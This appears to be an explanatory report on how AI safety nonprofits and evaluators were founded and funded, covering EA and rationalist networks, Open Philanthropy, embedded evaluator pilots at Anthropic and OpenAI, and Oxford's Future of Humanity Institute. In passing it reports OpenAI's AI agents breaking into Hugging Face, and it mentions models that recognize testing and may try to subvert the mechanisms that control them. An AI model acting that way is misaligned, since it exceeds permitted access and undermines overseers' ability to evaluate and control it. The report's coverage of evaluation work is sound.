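# Founding networks behind AI safety nonprofits and evaluation organizations

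## The networks, the funders and the organizations

AI safety nonprofits are charities that study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Evaluation organizations are charities or companies, separate from the AI developers, that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Most of these organizations are less than ten years old, and a fairly small set of people and funders helped start many of them. An organization's founding lineage is the set of networks that its founders, first money, first board and legal host came from.

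Evaluators' founding ties began to matter in practice in the autumn of 2026, when two frontier AI companies (companies that train the most capable general AI models) let evaluators work inside their offices. On October 15 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto publication.

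OpenAI followed on November 16, naming four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

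OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, may request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. By December 4, Apollo had said that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's pilot too, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that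 it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The four organizations differ in legal form and origin. METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Apollo has been a public benefit corporation since January 2026, a for-profit company whose charter obliges it to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Goodfire is a company that reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. Apollo's founders started it under an existing charity's legal status. University researchers started Transluce, and venture capital funded Goodfire.

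Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That rule does not cover friendships, shared offices or shared donors, all of which critics have complained about. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic allows it. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

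METR's next large assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is some evidence against the charge of closeness, since its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research worried many people in the field. Gyges has the stronger argument on authority. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and did, but readers still cannot check the evidence.

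### Four networks

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, with its own organizations and funders, that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members came to see advanced AI as one of the most serious risks to humanity. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, ties between EA and AI safety strengthened in 2013. EA offers people starting an organization grants, charities willing to act as a legal host, and an audience of potential recruits. Apollo's founders, for example, posted their launch announcement on the movement's online forum.

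The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It overlaps with EA but is older and distinct. Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, became the initial material for LessWrong. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission was at first to build a friendly, self-improving AI, but from 2007 it turned towards reducing the danger from an unfriendly one. The institute took its present name in 2013 and sold the "Singularity" brand. It was an early employer and the source of many of the arguments that later founders took up or reacted against.

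Academic machine learning is the network of professors, doctoral students, university laboratories and conferences in which most AI research used to take place. It came to safety later. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, the year of the widely read paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety followed in 2018. A university can give a new group a legal home, students and a reputation before the group has raised any money of its own. (Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which dates from 2005, had the university home but grew out of philosophy.)

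The last of the four networks consists of the AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their staff learn how the most capable models work, and some then leave to study or test such models from outside. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Barnes had worked at OpenAI on safety targets and methods for overseeing models, and had also worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting, according to METR's profile *Beth Barnes*. Departures can also produce competitors, as when Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic.

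These networks share people, money and buildings. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the EA network, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2019 it began using the Committee for Effective Altruism Support to decide the size of some grants, including those to MIRI, so an EA committee was helping to set the budget of the rationalist community's main institute. In 2022 the team from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research led a large investment round in Anthropic. That year FTX's founders were also financing the FTX Future Fund, a grant programme for safety work. An organization can easily have a founder from industry, initial funding from EA and an office full of rationalists, so any single label for it depends on which of these one counts.

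### The funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and soon became the funder that could pay for an entire organization. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), by 2026 it was supporting Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, with a $36 million grant. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

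The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Recommenders review applications and propose sums, and the donor pays. Tallinn had supported the field since its early years. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, distributed grants on his behalf from 2017 until it handed that job to SFF in 2019. His giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, largely because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen and he had made a pledge the year before.

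The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 as one of the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool donations and let a committee choose the recipients. It reorganized in 2018 to make grants more regularly. By 2020 it was increasingly funding individuals, while Open Philanthropy and SFF made large grants to established organizations. This made LTFF an obvious first place to apply for someone who had a project but no institution.

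Wealthy individuals also gave directly. The technology investor Peter Thiel was a key early backer of the field but seems to have stopped giving after 2015. In 2017, people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency made many donations to MIRI.

Some organizations have since raised money from well outside these circles. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organization TED, raised roughly $38 million for joint work by METR and the research institute RAND, of which METR received about $17 million (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR calls this its first funding on an institutional scale. Its listed sources of support now include SFF's recommendations, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation.

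Much more money may come from the AI companies' own success. According to Stan, Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Funding for independent scrutiny of the companies would then depend partly on the companies' value. METR already excludes some of this money by refusing donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

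### How a safety nonprofit comes to exist

An organization begins with a founder who has a research idea and some reason for others to trust it. The founder can come from any of the four networks. Founders from companies have experience with the newest models, those from universities have a publication record, and those from the EA and rationalist communities know the arguments about AI safety and the people who make grants.

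The next step is a first grant, usually enough for a few salaries. EA funders and Tallinn are strongest at this step because they have been willing to fund safety organizations with no track record. Apollo's founders, for example, went public in 2023 and wrote in *Announcing Apollo Research* that they would hire once they had closed their funding gap. Open Philanthropy made a grant for the launch in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and later recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support (*Apollo Research general support*).

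In the United States, a new charity must apply to the Internal Revenue Service for recognition as a 501(c)(3) organization, the status that lets donors deduct their gifts. Approval can take longer than founders are willing to wait. Luthien, a small safety nonprofit, was still waiting when it decided to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit structure. It had also joined a start-up programme, running from January to April 2026, that admits only for-profits.

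Fiscal sponsorship avoids the delay. An established charity takes on the new project as part of its own organization. It receives donations under its own tax status, employs the staff, runs the payroll and signs the contracts, commonly for a percentage of the project's income. The founders direct the daily work, but the sponsor is the legal entity, and its board is responsible for what the project does. Charities in the EA network have often acted as sponsors. The Centre for Effective Altruism, for example, temporarily sponsored the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) when it left Oxford. A university can do much the same for a research group.

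A charity cannot simply give its property to a private business, so leaving a sponsor takes some care. When Apollo became a PBC, it hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to keep, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price (Apollo Research, 2026). The nonprofit's remaining funds are to continue serving its original mission. The PBC raised new money in a seed round led by the investment firm 50Y.

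A project under a sponsor has no board with legal powers of its own, so organizations that start this way often form one late. Board members can dismiss the chief executive or change the mission, and funders, friends and former colleagues can all become members. Apollo's new board has three seats, including one for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission before other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

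First hires usually come through people the founders already know, online forums or shared offices such as Constellation. This is perhaps the step where networks have the most influence and the hardest one to document, because friendships, unlike grants and board seats, mostly leave no public record.

### What an evaluation organization does

An evaluator first needs access to a model. It then gives the model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or tendency, studies what the model does, and reports to the developer, the public or both. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The subjects of the GPT-5 tests included long autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

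For years, evaluators usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also lies in the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone cannot measure, and models can recognize when they are being tested. Apollo argued that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a final test would have come too late to catch it.

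METR had moved in this direction before the autumn agreements. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before they answer.

Evaluators disagree about who should pay for evaluations. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo wants evaluation to resemble other established industries. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, and it refuses other grants or investments from any organization it evaluates. Each arrangement leaves the evaluator partly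 dependent on the developer, if only for access.

### Main foundings

- 2000: MIRI
- 2005: Future of Humanity Institute
- 2014: Future of Life Institute
- 2015: OpenAI
- 2016: Center for Human-Compatible AI
- 2018: GovAI
- 2019: CSET
- 2021: Anthropic, ARC, Redwood Research
- 2022: Center for AI Safety, Epoch AI, FAR AI
- 2023: Apollo Research, METR
- 2024: Goodfire, Transluce

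## When a founder or organization counts as linked to effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) has no membership list. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), it also has no leader or spokesperson, and a participant at its New York conference in October called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". The Centre for Effective Altruism distinguishes six levels of involvement, from "audience" to "leadership", according to communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. People at any of these levels could be called "linked to EA", and writers who use the phrase seldom specify how much involvement they mean.

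The effective altruism label is now a political liability. In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described such attacks as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it turns into law. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked evaluators too. Anyone who applies the label should therefore have public evidence for it, of which there are six main kinds.

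### Six kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is the founder's own description, which researchers can look for in interviews, personal websites, old forum posts and archived biographies. Researchers often mistake silence for denial, or treat a recent denial as the whole story. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) says that scandals, especially the downfall of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, led many effective altruists to renounce the name. Some founders, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, have distanced themselves from the movement, so a founder's statement needs a date.

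Weiss-Blatt collected forum discussions, mostly from 2011 to 2020, in which well-known effective altruists and rationalists advised each other to talk about global poverty in public and to keep quieter about AI. The discussions suggest that people were franker on forums than on their organizations' websites, which is another reason to read old posts. But they are about playing down a cause, and they don't show that any founder concealed a tie to EA.

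The next kind of evidence is earlier jobs, grants and fellowships at EA or rationalist organizations. Archived team pages and CVs record the jobs, and funds' payout reports record many of the grants. It is easy to combine these records into a long series of weak connections. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) examines the leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that supported an open letter in which AI company employees asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Its chief executive, Page Hedley, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, an EA-linked adviser to donors, from 2024 to 2025. The directorship is good evidence of a link. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley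 joined Longview, so the money is not evidence of Hedley's ties to EA.

Wang has much weaker evidence linking Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to effective altruism, and none of it is a job at an EA organization. Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang calls the institute's founder an effective altruist but cites no source. Adler also gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from Anthropic through an intermediary.

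To identify the first institutional funder, researchers usually start with the grant databases that funders publish, then turn to Form 990, the annual return that most US charities file. The public copy of a charity's return normally leaves out its donors' names, so researchers look at the giver's return instead. Private foundations list every grant they pay on their returns. A grant made in January can take almost two years to appear, and when a donor gives through an intermediary fund, the return may name only the intermediary.

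A large grant can also be mistaken for a first one. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reports that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND dates from 1948, so the grant is irrelevant to its founding. Open Philanthropy did, however, commit its money to CSET before the centre opened.

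An incubator or fiscal sponsor usually names its projects on its website, and a project's donation page often names the sponsor in small print. A hosted project files no Form 990 of its own, and its first grants are in the sponsor's accounts, so someone who searches for a filing may wrongly conclude that the project had no money. Hosting doesn't always imply endorsement. Some sponsors choose projects for their ideas and coach the founders, while others will run the payroll of almost any eligible charity for a fee.

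A funder can also act as an incubator. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to the funder, until they could set up their own legal entity, and that the funder was not actively involved in choosing or placing fellows. Bordelon then found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that described the fellowship as open to candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also stressed ideological diversity. That wording was gone from Horizon's page by 2023, so researchers need archived copies.

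Form 990 is very useful for identifying the founding board, since a charity must list everyone who served as a director during the year. The first return may still miss a director who resigned early, and researchers sometimes count directors who joined years later. They can also mistake a tie between two evaluators for a tie to EA. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. This connection matters to anyone who wants evaluators to check each other, but it links METR or Transluce to EA only if Dattani has a tie to EA.

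The weakest of the six is the channel an organization used for its launch and first hiring. Launch posts and old job advertisements are easy to find, but a founder who needs staff familiar with arguments about AI risk will advertise where such people read, whatever the founder thinks of the movement. Apollo's launch post on the EA Forum shows whom its founders wanted to reach, but evidence about whom they hired would be stronger.

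Worry about AI does not count as a link to effective altruism, because it is too common across the field. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

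### Three thresholds

Under the strict threshold, an organization is EA-linked if at least one founder has said publicly that they are an effective altruist. A statement from around the time of founding or earlier counts even if the founder later stopped calling themselves one.

The middle threshold requires at least two independent kinds of evidence, one of which must be about people rather than money. Evidence about people includes self-description, earlier jobs, the founding board, and fellowships that gave the founder colleagues and a place to work. Evidence about money and support includes funders, sponsors, and stipends sent to someone working alone. A launch channel can serve as the second kind of evidence but cannot meet the requirement for evidence about people. Ties are independent only if neither produced the other, so when a funder makes a board seat a condition of its grant,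 the seat and the grant count as one piece of evidence about money.

The broad threshold requires any one of the six kinds.

Several pieces of evidence of the same kind count as one. Before Guidelight, Hedley also held a fellowship at CSET and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. All of this is evidence about earlier jobs, so it counts once. It is enough for Guidelight to meet the broad threshold, but a researcher would still need evidence about its initial funding, sponsor, board or launch to show that it meets the middle one.

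The strict threshold produces few false positives but probably many false negatives. For example, eNCA describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who now keeps his distance, and Scribner notes that neither he nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Anthropic therefore fails the strict test on their account, despite the deep EA ties that Time magazine found among its early staff and funders. It easily passes the broad test because Moskovitz took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" because of Amodei's past, a much stronger claim than any of these tests supports.

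A founder could pass the strict test but fail the middle one by claiming the effective altruist label without having any other tie to the movement, though such a founder would be unusual.

### An invented organization

In a hypothetical example, Ines, who had just finished a doctorate in machine learning, and Tom, a software engineer, founded Lantern Evals in 2022. A researcher starts investigating it four years later and finds things in this order.

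| What the researcher finds | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's database lists a $400,000 start-up grant | No | No | Yes |
| A launch post on the EA Forum names an EA charity as fiscal sponsor, and Form 990 lists an Open Philanthropy employee on the first board, a seat the grant required | No | No | Yes |
| An archived page shows that Tom spent 2019 on the staff of 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice charity | No | Yes | Yes |
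| In a forum comment from 2018, Tom writes "as an effective altruist" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the middle verdict stays the same even though the researcher now has a grant, a sponsor, a launch post and a director. The first three provided money, hosting and an audience, and the director came with the grant. An academic with no interest in EA could have acquired all four in 2022 by accepting the help on offer, but would have been less likely to spend a year at 80,000 Hours, as Tom did.

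Lantern's first and last rows differ only because the researcher searched further, so organizations with extensive records will tend to score higher than equally connected ones whose founders posted little. Any middle or strict count is best treated as a minimum. A broad count can be too high, because a single grant is enough to establish a link.

The verdict also obscures Ines's entirely academic background. A careful entry for Lantern would list one founder from academia, one from EA, and first funding from EA.

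### EA or rationalist, founder or funder

If Tom had spent 2019 at MIRI, he would have had a rationalist tie instead of an EA one. Based on the first three rows, Lantern would then not have met the middle threshold for either network, although most newspaper readers would have assumed a link to EA either way.

Rationalists and effective altruists have different origins. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the rationalists to a transhumanist community that looked forward to a "post-human" future and reorganized around MIRI and LessWrong in the late 2000s and early 2010s. A group of Oxford academics gave EA its name in 2011. By Campos and Schiff's account, influence over work on AI risk moved from the circle around MIRI to people from the EA movement in 2015 and 2016. The newcomers were less pessimistic than MIRI about making AI safe, and they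 expected AI to improve gradually rather than in one sudden leap. That disagreement affected what kind of organization each side wanted to found, since gradual progress leaves time to experiment on existing models.

Campos and Schiff name Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, as the central figures of the shift. They place Amodei in the EA group based on his network and outlook, whether or not he accepts the label.

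Many people belong to both the rationalist and effective altruism networks. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* treats rationality and effective altruism as two communities that together shape the debate on AI risk. Weiss-Blatt describes Oliver Habryka as a fund manager at LTFF, a grantmaker for SFF and the leader of the team behind LessWrong. A report should record both ties for people like him. An SFF grant can meet the broad test for either network, so it can't be used to distinguish between them. LTFF is run within EA, so its grants count as EA money even when a rationalist approved them.

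Founders and funders need separate entries as well. Founder lineage is the set of networks the founders came from, and funder lineage is the set that supplied the first money. The two often differ, since an ex-OpenAI engineer can start a group on a grant from Open Philanthropy and a committed effective altruist can raise venture capital. Much of the disagreement about the EA label comes from people using evidence about one lineage to make claims about the other.

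### Counting by money and association

Weiss-Blatt is the best-known critic who tracks EA funding. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she wrote that EA had funded the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem with half a billion dollars since 2014. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported that by November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion and her map covered hundreds of groups. She traced much of the money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI.

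Politico's reporting linked people and organizations to effective altruism through personal and professional ties as well as funding. Bordelon noted that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a home with her brother, and that an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. He also called Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and CSET's founding director, a luminary of the EA community, and RAND's Jeff Alstott a well-known effective altruist, without quoting either man on the subject. A week later, in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) described most of the city's new AI think tanks as linked to EA.

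The organizations mostly answered that donors do not control them. CSET's spokesperson told Bordelon that the center has complete discretion over its research, and RAND's spokesperson said that strict rules keep funders from influencing its findings. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees in AI policy don't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed. Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories and blogs that use similar language, but similar language is poor evidence that they coordinate.

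These answers address control, but not where the organizations came from. Bordelon's evidence about jobs, boards and marriages is harder to dismiss than the grants, because an organization can get a grant by applying, without any personal ties to the funder. Even so, a marriage or a shared flat is a tie between two people, and it fits none of the six kinds unless it led to a grant, a job or a board seat.

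The same standard should apply to the critics of AI safety. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts attacking safety advocates and sorted them into nine lines of argument, including EA as a "doomer cult" and complaints about METR. He found that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had promoted much of this criticism. He also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, and he accepted that many safety groups are well funded. His charts show who spread the message and when, but like Weiss-Blatt's map, they are weaker evidence of a common plan.

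People labeled as EA often reply that accepting a grant does not mean joining a movement, and that one funder supported nearly everyone. The claim about funding is close to right. Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the field's main grantmaker and put its grants at $330 million by 2023. That is about two thirds of Weiss-Blatt's half-billion-dollar total, although the two figures may not cover the same groups. *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*, on LessWrong, also describes Open Philanthropy as the primary backer of both AI safety and EA.

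There were few alternative funders. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, LTFF describes itself as one of the only organizations that fund early-stage safety researchers outside the big laboratories and also help people move into the field. That is a fundraising appeal, so some exaggeration is likely, but the field was small. Coefficient Giving estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

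An Open Philanthropy grant is stronger evidence that a founder comes from EA when a smaller share of founders from outside EA receive one. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all safety founders come from EA and that 90% of those get a grant. If 80% of the other founders also get one, learning that a founder received a grant raises the chance that they come from EA from 50% to only 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). If only 10% of the others get one, the chance rises to 90%.

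The real percentages are unknown, because funders publish their grants but seldom their rejections. There is some reason to doubt that the figure for outsiders was as high as 80%. Campos and Schiff point out that early funders had to back people without the usual credentials, since the field had no degrees or established programmes to judge them by. Those funders probably relied on personal reputation, which would have favoured people their staff or their staff's friends already knew. If so, a first grant to an unknown 25-year-old is stronger evidence of a network tie than a grant to a professor with an established laboratory.

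If one funder supported nearly everyone, as the reply says, its judgement also helped decide which organizations came to exist, and groups it turned down may never have started. According to Campos and Schiff, defenders of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI have argued that without it OpenAI would have raised money a little earlier or from someone else. Few two-person nonprofits in 2021 had those options. Weiss-Blatt's method is a reasonable way to measure dependence on the funder but a poor way to find out what a founder believed.

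A grant's date matters for the same reason. By 2024 METR could raise money through the Audacious Project. Going to an EA funder is more of a choice for a founder with options like that than for one who has no other funder to apply to.

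## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the governance organizations that came out of it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, six years before effective altruism had a name. Nobody could take a degree in the risks of advanced AI then, and hardly any funder would pay for research on them, but Oxford gave FHI's researchers salaries, desks and an affiliation that officials and journalists took seriously. FHI also had to follow the university's rules on hiring, pay and grants. Those rules eventually stopped it from growing, and people who wanted to do more had to do it elsewhere.

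### A three-year project

The institute's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom learned of Martin's plans from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift funded a few people for three years.

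Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, describes a group of three salaried researchers and a director who sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Their first major project, which the EU financed, was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject only after 2009, when one chapter of a book that Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest and turned into the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Anders Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 and warns that his account is not unbiased, but he gives most of the sums:

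| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through what became the Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2012–2014 | A private donor, as a supplement | £225,000 |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Other private donors | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | $1.8 million |
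| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The European Research Council added €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy's two grants came to £14.9 million, more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in FHI's first decade.

FHI used the new money to expand to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2018 it started a scholarship for Oxford doctoral students and a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. It mostly hired on contracts of two or three years, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. Sandberg roughly estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired. Most hires would therefore have left within a few years even if the institute had thrived, and many would have been looking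 for somewhere to continue the same work.

FHI's neighbours changed along with its funders. For years it shared an office building with an academic centre, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. In 2021 it moved to Trajan House, which also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism already had close ties. They had run a joint policy project, and Toby Ord, a senior FHI researcher, had helped found the effective altruism movement.

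### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from raising money or hiring. As a result, much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant remained unspent. Relations between FHI and the faculty had been poor for some time. FHI's administrators had a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

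FHI also lost projects because of the rules. FHI researcher Jan Kulveit ran a COVID-19 forecasting project and found a donor willing to pay for a bigger one. Ough reports that the university could not easily accept the grant, partly because Kulveit wanted to spend it on outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024, according to its closing statement.

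Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. In a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, it thanked the researchers and called the closure a "difficult decision" (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

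In January 2023, Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, after hearing that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended and investigated him, then concluded that August that he did not hold racist views. The email damaged FHI's reputation, and some people have linked it to the closure, but it cannot explain a freeze that began more than two years before he published it.

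Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Others who worked there criticized the institute more harshly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute constantly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative. The example of the Global Priorities Institute gives their version some support. It also studied large questions about the future and was still operating under the same faculty when Ough's article came out in November 2024, so an institute that looked more like a normal philosophy department could evidently survive the faculty's rules.

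### GovAI leaves Oxford

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had left by then. It began as a research group at Yale in 2016. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, came to FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. He relaunched the programme as GovAI in 2018 and published a research agenda that helped define the field.

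GovAI was attracting money in its own name before it left Oxford. Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher to visit GovAI. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the grant to May 2020. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity outside the university. According to Open Philanthropy, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which also helped decide MIRI's grants, set the amount.

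Sandberg writes that GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Philosophy Faculty's restrictions. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, which GovAI wrote at the time, gives a more specific cause. DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. But GovAI had already been considering becoming a nonprofit because it expected much less administration, so it probably wanted to leave for the reason Sandberg gives and left when it did because of Dafoe's job offer.

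Most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, which made it easier to leave Oxford. FHI's senior staff also discussed leaving, moving to the physics faculty, or handing management to a chief executive. Ough found that they valued the Oxford connection too much to leave.

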